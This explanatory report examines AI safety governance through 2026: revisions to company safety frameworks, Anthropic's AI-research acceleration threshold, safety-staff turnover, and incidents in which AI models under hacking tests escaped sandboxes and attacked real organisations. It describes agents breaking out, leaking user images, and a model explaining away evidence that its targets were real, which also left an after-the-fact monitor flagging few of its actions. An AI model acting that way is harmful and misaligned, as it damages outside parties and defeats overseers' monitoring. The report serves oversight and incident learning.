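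The UK institute has so far achieved more with advanced models than the AI Office, which has not yet announced a finding against any developer. The comparison is a little unfair, because the AI Office has had its powers for only four months and has many duties that the institute lacks. But it suggests that a skilled team can be useful without legal power as long as companies cooperate and the government listens. The US centre lost much of its influence when its government stopped listening, and no British law protects the UK institute from the same loss.

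Giving the UK institute legal powers, such as the power to fine developers, might make companies less open with it about their unreleased models. The American nuclear industry avoids this problem by keeping INPO's confidential ratings separate from the government regulator's enforcement. The EU has put its technical and enforcement staff in the same office, so its dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic may show how much companies are willing to tell experts who can also punish them.

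## Have AI companies' safety frameworks grown stronger with use?

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, proposed company safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

The companies argue that by starting so early, they can practise a framework, correct it and let others copy it before a dangerous model arrives. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that the policy has worked as a "forcing function". A company's promise to have certain protections ready before its models reach a certain ability gives its engineers a reason to build them in time.

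Copying was the easiest part. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies. But England's hospitals also copied Michigan's checklist, so the number of copies is weak evidence that the frameworks work. The revisions are more informative:

| Framework | Added or made more precise | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (September 2023) | No training or release of models that could cause catastrophe without adequate safeguards | Starting point |
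| Anthropic 2.0 (October 2024) | Clearer testing rules and better tracking of compliance | Tests every six months instead of three |
| Anthropic 2.1 (March 2025) | Separate thresholds for automating junior research and for dramatically faster progress | None announced |
| Anthropic 2.2 (May 2025) | Clearer scope for one security standard | Protection against sophisticated insiders under that standard |
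| Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026) | Regular risk reports and public safety goals | The promise to keep risk acceptable whatever rivals do |
| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | Clearer threshold for faster progress and a stronger role for outside reviewers | None announced |
| OpenAI beta (December 2023) | No release of models above "medium" risk | Starting point |
| OpenAI 2 (April 2025) | Risks from misaligned models inside the company | Persuasion as a tracked risk, and the "medium" limit |
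| Google DeepMind 1.0 (May 2024) | Warning levels for autonomy, biology, hacking and AI research | Starting point |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 (February 2025) | Models that deceive their developers | Autonomy as a separate area |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 (September 2025) | More kinds of risk, including manipulation | None announced |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 (April 2026) | Stronger security and a section on governance | None announced |

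### Anthropic's corrections and its rewrite

Anthropic's first major revision of its safety policy is good evidence that practice helps. After a year, the company checked whether it had followed the policy and found four shortcomings. It had finished one round of tests three days late and changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do, so they might have understated the danger. In one field, the tests could not establish the policy's safety margin, which was meant to give warning before models grew sixfold in scale. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

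The remedies made the policy clearer but also looser. Anthropic doubled the time between tests because it thought rushed tests were worse, and it acknowledged that its methods could not yet confidently predict the safety margin. Both reasons are sensible, but a company that only wanted an easier rule could have given them too.

The May 2025 change is harder to explain as learning. Anthropic's "ASL-3" security standard, which protects a model from theft, had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Engineers preparing to release Claude Opus 4 may have discovered that the old wording required more than anyone had intended. Even so, the revision made the standard easier to meet eight days before Anthropic released that model, the first to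 which it applied the standard.

The largest change came in February 2026. Until then, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced this commitment with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company will follow the more demanding industry list only where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

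Anthropic says it gave up a firm promise because the danger to society depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful company will lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. This could happen, and Anthropic expected it to, but the company concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen".

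Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's rewrite of the policy broke promises on which people had based important decisions. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, is more sympathetic. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, and it welcomes the new risk reports, although they rely largely on Anthropic's own account. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Both criticisms can be right, because openly withdrawing a promise is better than secretly breaking it but still shows that outsiders could not rely on it.

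The new reports did produce disclosures that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company revealed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz, who had doubted that the reports would be useful, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong. The gap is a serious failure in a safeguard that Anthropic had promised to maintain, but the public might never have heard of it without the reports.

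### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI loosened its main release rule in version 2 of its safety framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Under version 2, it could release a "high" risk model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and it would consider releasing a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's conditions for such an adjustment included announcing it publicly and keeping its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

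OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk. It said it would deal with political manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it wanted to focus more sharply on the risks that matter most and strengthen the requirements for reducing them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the watchdog blog AI Lab Watch, called the new version "clearly better" because it explained how tests and safeguards fit together and took misalignment inside the company seriously. It also called the framework "totally inadequate", partly because OpenAI didn't specify how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

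Google DeepMind has changed its framework less dramatically. The first version set critical capability levels, points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. In September 2025 the company announced that it was adding more kinds of risk and refining how it assessed them (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The additions included harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework. The two companies had similar evidence but reached opposite conclusions about whether this danger belonged in a safety framework.

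Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026, less than two months after Anthropic's rewrite. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, explains that the company raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover threats from insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. This is some evidence against GovAI's fear that others would weaken their frameworks. However, the analysis calls the new governance section "thin" and notes that the framework still depends on the company's own judgement. Google DeepMind also had less to retract, because it describes its framework as protocols that "aim" to address severe risks.

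### When Anthropic reached a threshold

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner. Under version 3.4 of its safety framework, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it can "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier pace and automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

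Anthropic counts two years of progress in one year as double the pace. If models normally get nine times better each year on some measure of scale and efficiency, two normal years multiply to 81, so an 81-fold gain in a single year would count as a doubling. Anthropic clarified this after readers noted that version 3.0 of its framework could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity. The two measures can give very different results. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October 2026, staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the models themselves were improving only about twice as fast as before.

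Anthropic's evidence on this threshold was weak at first. Its February 2026 risk report relied on a survey of 16 staff to argue that automated research posed very little risk. In May, METR (2026) found this evidence inadequate and accepted the conclusion only because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk. Even if 16 randomly chosen staff had all given the same answer, about one in six of their colleagues could still have disagreed.

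By August Anthropic was using better measures, but its public summary was more reassuring than its private one. The company told the public that AI was accelerating its progress by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. It concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the danger from the company's July models was low but that the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Zinner explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

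"Less than two" was literally correct for a figure of 1.97, but it was a poor summary because it suggested a comfortable distance from a threshold that Anthropic could not rule out having crossed.

METR also spent 11 weeks measuring the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team studied results for unreleased models, along with computing and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

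The uncertainty is much wider than the gap between 1.97 and 2. METR's benchmark estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analysed the tests, and its estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. Anthropic had also improved relatively slowly before late 2025, which may exaggerate the later increase. Defining the threshold precisely has clarified the disagreement over whether it was crossed, but has not settled it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, argues that the threshold appears to have been crossed.

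In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned investors on 26 October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published an assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible because the assessment concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the company's research as a whole.

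Basing the decision on expectations makes sense, because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time it appears in test results. But outsiders can't check the decision, because Anthropic's forecasts are among the evidence METR says it could not share. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Companies can be liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, so securities law may have influenced the timing and wording of the disclosure as much as the framework did.

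### What the threshold changed

When Anthropic meets this threshold, it plans to record all critical AI development inside the company and use AI to search the records for security threats. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and a better internal search for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

Some of this work was under way before November, as Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule, the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks. The system was meant to match or exceed the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders the company pays to find them. Anthropic judged its own success, but it had published the goal and the deadline in advance. This is the best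 example of a framework prompting a company to build capacity before it was needed.

Reaching the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. Under version 2.2, a similar finding would have required stronger safeguards before the company could continue. Anthropic's recommendations for all companies at this threshold include security that could resist the strongest state hackers and controls that even a chief executive could not evade, but it says it "cannot commit" to following them on its own. When the threshold was reached, Anthropic could measure it much better than in 2023 but had committed to doing less in response.

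OpenAI has faced a similar test with hacking. It rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", the highest level in its framework, and the UK institute said that both models' success against its hardest simulated network supported the rating. So OpenAI did not avoid the rating by interpreting the definition in its own favour. Under version 2, a "Critical" rating requires safeguards during development as well as before release, which is sensible given that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July.

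The rating did not prevent OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. The 2023 framework might not have prevented it either, because its "medium" limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards. How well the safeguards work is therefore crucial, but the UK institute tested the models with them turned off, so its result doesn't measure this.

### Outside reviewers see more than they can publish

Anthropic has given METR more access over time. METR (2025) used drafts and some private material to review the company's first report on whether its models might sabotage its work. For their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. They explained that newer terms would govern later work. For the November assessment, METR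 controlled its conclusions and could disclose where Anthropic had removed something important.

The reviews also had some effect. After METR criticised the February report, Anthropic prepared changes to it. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, has been able to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. METR's staff have learned a lot about how to assess an AI company, but the public has to trust their judgement, and other reviewers can't easily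 learn from the redacted evidence.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have not opened themselves to a published review of this depth on the same question, so Anthropic's faults are more visible partly because it let someone look for them. In a wider comparison, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on pledges they had made from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, but the average was only about half. For protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers used only what companies had disclosed, so these scores also depend on how open each company was. A company with excellent but secret security would have scored badly.

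### Practice or competition?

Practice has clearly improved how the companies define and measure danger. Anthropic replaced a small staff survey with data on the pace of progress, and OpenAI worked out more carefully how tests and safeguards fit together. But competition has weakened the companies' promises to hold back. Anthropic itself gave its rivals' conduct as the reason for version 3.0 of its framework, and OpenAI wrote a clause about rivals into its own.

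Some revisions could be either corrections of mistakes or concessions to competition, and their timing can help distinguish the two. A company that is correcting mistakes should sometimes tighten a rule shortly before it applies to a new model, whereas most late changes by a company giving in to competition should make release easier. Anthropic's change to its insider rule fits the second pattern, but a single example is weak evidence. Researchers could compare the dates of all revisions with the dates of major releases, including those by rivals.

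It would also help to know how often a framework has changed a decision. A company could publish each case in which its framework delayed a release, restricted who could use a model or required an added safeguard. If a framework has never led its company to act against its commercial interests, its rules may only describe what the company would have done anyway. A long record of such decisions would be strong evidence that practice had made the framework more effective, even if its wording had become looser.

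Rules that apply to every developer provide another test, because companies need not fear that complying will put them behind competitors. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. In May 2026 it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on how it would meet Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). That document's risk tiers cover hacking, weapons, loss of control and "harmful manipulation", the same four dangers that the EU's code of practice singles out. OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and still left persuasion out of it, but it tracked manipulation again once every major developer was expected to under European rules.

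## Do AI companies keep their safety staff and learn from incidents?

A safety framework can require a test, but employees have to run it, interpret the result and persuade managers to act on it. If those employees leave, the company may no longer have the skill to apply its own rule.

### Safety teams since 2023

OpenAI's changes to its safety teams are the best known. In July 2023 the company founded the Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into the rest of its research. It later closed two smaller teams, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment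 in February 2026.

*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI merged safety with research under a new vice-president, and that its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, announced his departure. The news came out in the same week that OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face. The merger probably did not cause the attack, but OpenAI was changing who ran its safety work while its staff had not yet noticed anything wrong.

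A reasonable argument for such mergers is that safety staff who sit with the researchers hear about a new model early. Meta made a similar argument in November 2023, when it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most members to its generative AI products. The risk is that one manager then decides both how fast to develop a model and how much to check it, which could leave safety staff as dependent as NASA's were. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's safety staff can still delay a release if the head of research objects.

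Google DeepMind looks steadier. Its main team working on the safety of advanced AI reported growing by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% by August 2024, nearly doubling in less than two years, but growth doesn't show how many people left. CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of xAI's already small safety team had left within weeks.

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and many safety researchers have followed them, but Anthropic loses people too. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at both companies publicly resigned within a week in February 2026. One was Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's research on safeguards.

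Resignations are hard to interpret without knowing how many people stayed. The best available figures cover all employees, not just safety staff. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. At those rates, the companies lose between 0.9% and 1.8% of these employees a month, less than half the rate at which AISI would lose staff if its "tours of duty" lasted two years on average.

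Safety staff may leave faster than their colleagues. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI in protest, estimated in August 2024 that departures that year had reduced its staff working on the safety of advanced AI from about 30 to 16. At OpenAI's general rate, a group of 30 would lose five or six people in a full year. Ordinary turnover would not explain so large a difference unless his count was badly wrong. No AI company appears to publish retention figures for its safety staff.

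### Where the leavers went

Much of what these people knew stayed in the field. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to lead similar research. According to SignalFire, OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as Anthropic's were to move to OpenAI. Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that more OpenAI staff had moved to Anthropic by July 2026.

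Others went to organisations that check the companies. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, founded AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI developers. METR's founder Beth Barnes, Jade Leung of AISI and Paul Christiano of the US centre all once worked at OpenAI. Collin Burns, who briefly led the US centre, had been on the Superalignment team.

Safety staff who left AI companies for outside oversight work have probably improved that oversight, because someone who has run a company's tests knows which records to ask for. But former employees have to respect confidentiality and can't stop a launch. Their old company still has to replace them, and some of what they knew about its systems is of little use anywhere else.

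A company can also lose its employees' trust without losing a safety specialist. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew wide attention because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. But Coxon had worked on making models more capable, and had been at Anthropic for only four months.

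*New York Magazine* interviewed Coxon and seven other former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to a summary on the Chinese site Huxiu, the eight had known about the dangers when they joined but had since lost faith in the companies and their leaders. Some described managers who listened carefully, promised changes and then did nothing. Eight former employees who agreed to talk to a magazine are not a fair sample. Still, in research on workplace accidents, staff belief in their managers' commitment was the part of safety climate most consistently linked to fewer injuries.

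### Nobody was looking

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered real organisations' computer systems during hacking tests. In these tests, testers give a model a fictional target and ask it to break in and find a piece of hidden information. They usually turn off the model's safeguards, so it is important to seal the test off from the internet.

OpenAI's agents escaped through a software flaw. Most of the other cases happened at Irregular, a testing firm that all four companies used. A configuration error there had left a supposedly sealed environment connected to the internet. One of Irregular's scenarios also used an invented company name that turned out to belong to a real website.

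| Test | When models entered real systems | How the developer found out | When the public heard of its role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | July | Hugging Face got in touch | 21 July |
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | January, and again from April | Its own review, after OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July, and September for the January case |
| OpenAI's models at Irregular | No date given | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
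| Google's models at Irregular | May | A notification at the end of July | September, after a newspaper report |

Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company stopped all its hacking tests the same day and had identified three incidents by the end of the next day. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic could find the incidents quickly, but for three months it had no particular reason to look. The two affected organisations it reached hadn't noticed them either.

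Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of its test records, which can easily miss rare events. Of the 141,006 runs it reviewed in July, six involved an attack on a real organisation. Someone who checked a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of finding any of them. They would have had to check 39% of the runs for a 95% chance.

Continuous monitoring worked better at AISI. OpenAI (2026) reports that when models went beyond the limits of an AISI test in July, security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the incident within about an hour. AISI had deliberately given those models internet access, so it had more reason to watch the traffic. But its experience suggests that Irregular's customers could have learned of the problem within days.

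The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not realise their models had broken out "for a second time" until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. If staff already knew about the first escape, they had not learned enough from it to detect the second.

### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. The models had been told they had no internet access, so they could arguably have mistaken the systems they attacked for part of the exercise.

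By September Anthropic had changed its mind, concluding that the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their task recklessly. In the most worrying case, researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original record with clearer evidence that the environment was real. The model still took harmful actions until the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

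The new diagnosis is more credible because it was less convenient for Anthropic, which could have kept blaming the test environment. It also means that sealing the environment properly is not enough, since a reckless model may do harm wherever it finds another gap. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that the scenario with the real company name revealed little about any particular model, because most leading models could easily have exploited such a poorly protected site. That may be true, but recklessness is still a fault even when several companies' models share it.

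Outside scrutiny helped Anthropic find a mistake in its own review. In August, while preparing records for METR to examine, staff discovered that their first search had missed some runs with internet access, including the January incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, many of them unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing its hacking tests, moving the riskiest to better-isolated systems and building a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen. It also asked outside testers to check before each test that the environment is sealed and the task is solvable, because models tend to look for other routes when a task is impossible. Prompts should now include an instruction not to use the internet, whereas the old ones only stated that the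 model had no access.

Many of these repairs are in software and procedures, which tend to preserve lessons better than memory. Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents. The new blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour. But an older system, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the events as not real. When researchers removed that reasoning, the share rose to about 50%. Anthropic is now changing the older system, and other companies that use similar monitoring could check for the same weakness.

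Newer models also behave better, but not because Anthropic learned from the incidents. In a simulated version of the most serious case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely until it investigated the incidents, so it attributes the improvement to earlier changes in training. In April, for instance, it had stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as rewarding models that cheated. Some flawed tasks had stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms.

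That spring Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and had rotated some researchers into safety and security work. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual jobs. This large, early investment in security strengthened many of the company's defences. But by Anthropic's own account it left out evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, and the next failure occurred in that area.

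### OpenAI's investigation

OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings about the Hugging Face attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI also let three researchers from METR and another research group, Redwood Research, work at its offices for a total of six days. METR took no payment. But its review didn't cover OpenAI's own investigation process or planned repairs, so the report doesn't establish whether OpenAI has fixed what went wrong.

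In late September OpenAI paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Pausing sets a company back against its rivals, so it is better evidence of learning than a promise. However, OpenAI paused about two months after the Hugging Face attack became public, and only after further disclosures, including that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Some people at OpenAI regarded the attack as a one-off. If that view prevails, the company may fix the specific flaw and neglect the wider problem, as NASA did when it fixed its booster seals.

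### Do lessons travel between companies?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs the main channel for sharing such information. In March 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about weaknesses in their models' safeguards, attempts to steal or manipulate models, and dangerous new capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants, but not xAI. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security.

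The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum later said this had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it gave no figures. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, had found it unclear how companies were using the information-sharing agreement. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to share, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the agreement works.

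It is unclear whether the channel helped in the summer of 2026. A model's ability to attack outside systems fits the three categories, but a testing firm's configuration error doesn't clearly fit any of them. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed nothing specifically about the incidents as of 10 September, but members may have discussed them privately. In the cases with a public record, companies learned of the problem in other ways. Anthropic started its review because of OpenAI's public announcement. It then told Irregular, which told OpenAI two days later. Sharing a testing firm exposed four companies to the same mistake, but it also helped the warning spread.

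Companies were less reliable about telling the public. Anthropic urged other developers to review their own tests, and Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company because of Irregular's error (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Meta promised Fortune (2026) a full retrospective. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google knew by the end of July that Gemini had done something similar, but thought it did not have to tell the public.

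Google confirmed the events in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. Kerns (2026) notes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini reportedly took no information from the three companies, so the harm may have been small. Irregular's configuration error was also already public. But other developers had to wait to learn that Gemini had attacked real systems too, which was useful evidence that the problem was not limited to Claude or OpenAI's agents.

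GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends closing such gaps by law, through mandatory reports of near misses, including those during training and testing, and independent investigations of the serious ones. Regulators would then check that companies had fixed the problems and shared the lessons. The Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary channels for near misses. It argues that broad reporting duties would make the important cases harder to spot, and that companies will share less if each admission could lead to a penalty.

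Google's silence shows the limits of voluntary disclosure. But Mills says that by September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour, many from tests designed to provoke it. No regulator could investigate them all. A workable rule could require companies to report whenever a model enters a real outside system without permission, and let them choose whether to share failed attempts inside a sealed test. GovAI also suggests trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. In American aviation, pilots similarly report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the regulator generally doesn't penalise unintentional violations.

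Companies and testers have begun to discuss common standards. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that they are reconsidering how to run hacking tests. Irregular is writing a white paper on safe testing, and OpenAI said it would bring together national institutes, evaluators and other developers. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the worst ones. Such a log would make it possible to tell whether incidents keep happening for the same reasons.

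### The missing study of safety culture

No published study seems to have followed safety culture inside an AI company over time. The closest substitutes examine documents or people who have left. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 90% for encouraging staff to speak up, because its policy promised anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. It gave the company 50% for its wider risk culture, where the policy mainly covered cybersecurity training. These scores measure what a company has promised, so they can't show whether junior staff would feel safe using the anonymous channel shortly before a launch.

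A better study would survey all technical staff with the same questions every few months, since safety climate scores can lose their predictive value quickly. An outside body should run it, so that employees can criticise their managers without being identified. The most useful questions would probably be whether managers delay work when someone raises a concern, and what happened the last time the respondent raised one.

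The researchers would also need records to compare with the answers. They could measure how long incidents go unnoticed, how often their causes recur and what share of high-risk tests someone monitors as they run. They should report retention separately for safety staff and record whether successors can run and explain the tests they inherit. Interviews with former staff would show whether they left for better offers or because they had stopped believing their managers.

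Comparing companies alone would not be enough, because there are far fewer leading AI developers than the chemical company's 42 sites, and even those were too few to give firm results on serious accidents. Researchers could learn more by following several dozen teams inside each company, especially if some changed managers or merged with a research group while others did not. A company that planned to merge its safety and research teams could survey both before and after, to learn whether the merger had made people more or less willing to raise concerns.

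## Would governments build capacity after a crisis anyway?

Anthropic searched its test records for attacks on real organisations only after OpenAI disclosed one. Many people think governments behave the same way and build serious oversight only after something goes badly wrong. If they are right, early spending changes little, because governments will provide the money, staff and legal power after a crisis anyway.

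### The case for waiting

Companies know what a new rule would cost them and lobby against it, while most of the people it would protect don't yet know they are in danger. A disaster changes this because the victims can now be identified, and a politician who opposes the rule has to answer to their families. Chatham House, a British international affairs think tank, cites Chernobyl, which led to international nuclear safety rules, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to stronger capital requirements for banks. Experts had long understood both risks, but governments acted only after these disasters.

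AI policy seems to fit the pattern. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, recalls telling someone from the national security world about nearly a decade of work on AI policy. The person laughed and replied, "No one cared about AI until Mythos."

Waiting also has advantages. Capacity built before a crisis is easy to cut, as the Office of Technology Assessment was, and may be designed for the wrong danger, as Britain's influenza plan was. A government that waits knows which danger it faces and can hire with emergency money.

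The pattern has exceptions, since both the EU and California passed AI laws without an AI disaster. People also remember the disasters that led to laws better than those that didn't, which makes the link look stronger than it is. More importantly, the argument explains when governments act but explains little about how well they do it. Chatham House itself thinks that whether post-crisis rules are effective or durable depends heavily on earlier preparation. American drug regulation is a good test of this, because reformers were already at work before both of its famous crises.

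### Sulfanilamide and thalidomide

Under a 1906 law, American companies could sell new drugs without testing them for safety. The FDA wanted a stronger law, and Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill in June 1933. Industry opposition helped delay that bill and its successors for more than four years.

In autumn 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and the company had checked the mixture's taste, look and smell but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938.

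The crisis explains the date, but the earlier work still mattered. The FDA sent out nearly all of its roughly 240 field staff, who traced the shipments and recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons the company had made. The few gallons they didn't recover caused all the deaths, so the toll could have been far higher without trained inspectors. Their legal power was much more limited. They could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which meant it should contain alcohol, when it contained none.

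Copeland's bill also gave Congress a text to pass. It covered factory inspections, cosmetics, medical devices and false claims, none of which had caused the poisonings. Without it, Congress might have passed only a narrow law on dangerous new medicines. However, the rival view is right about the most important rule, which required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. Congress added that rule in response to the deaths.

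That rule proved useful in 1960, when Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the FDA, received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in West Germany. The application would take effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey found the evidence incomplete and kept returning the application, which restarted the 60-day period each time. After reading a British report of nerve damage in patients, she asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew the drug because doctors had linked it to severe birth defects. About 10,000 affected babies were born worldwide, but only 17 of the known cases were in the United States.

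Kelsey had helped investigate the sulfanilamide poisonings as a student in Chicago in 1937. That crisis helped train the person who stopped thalidomide 23 years later, and it gave her the power to do it. Luck also played a part, because a less stubborn reviewer might have let the 60 days run out. But the law gave the FDA little control over drug trials, and the company had already given more than two million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors for that purpose.

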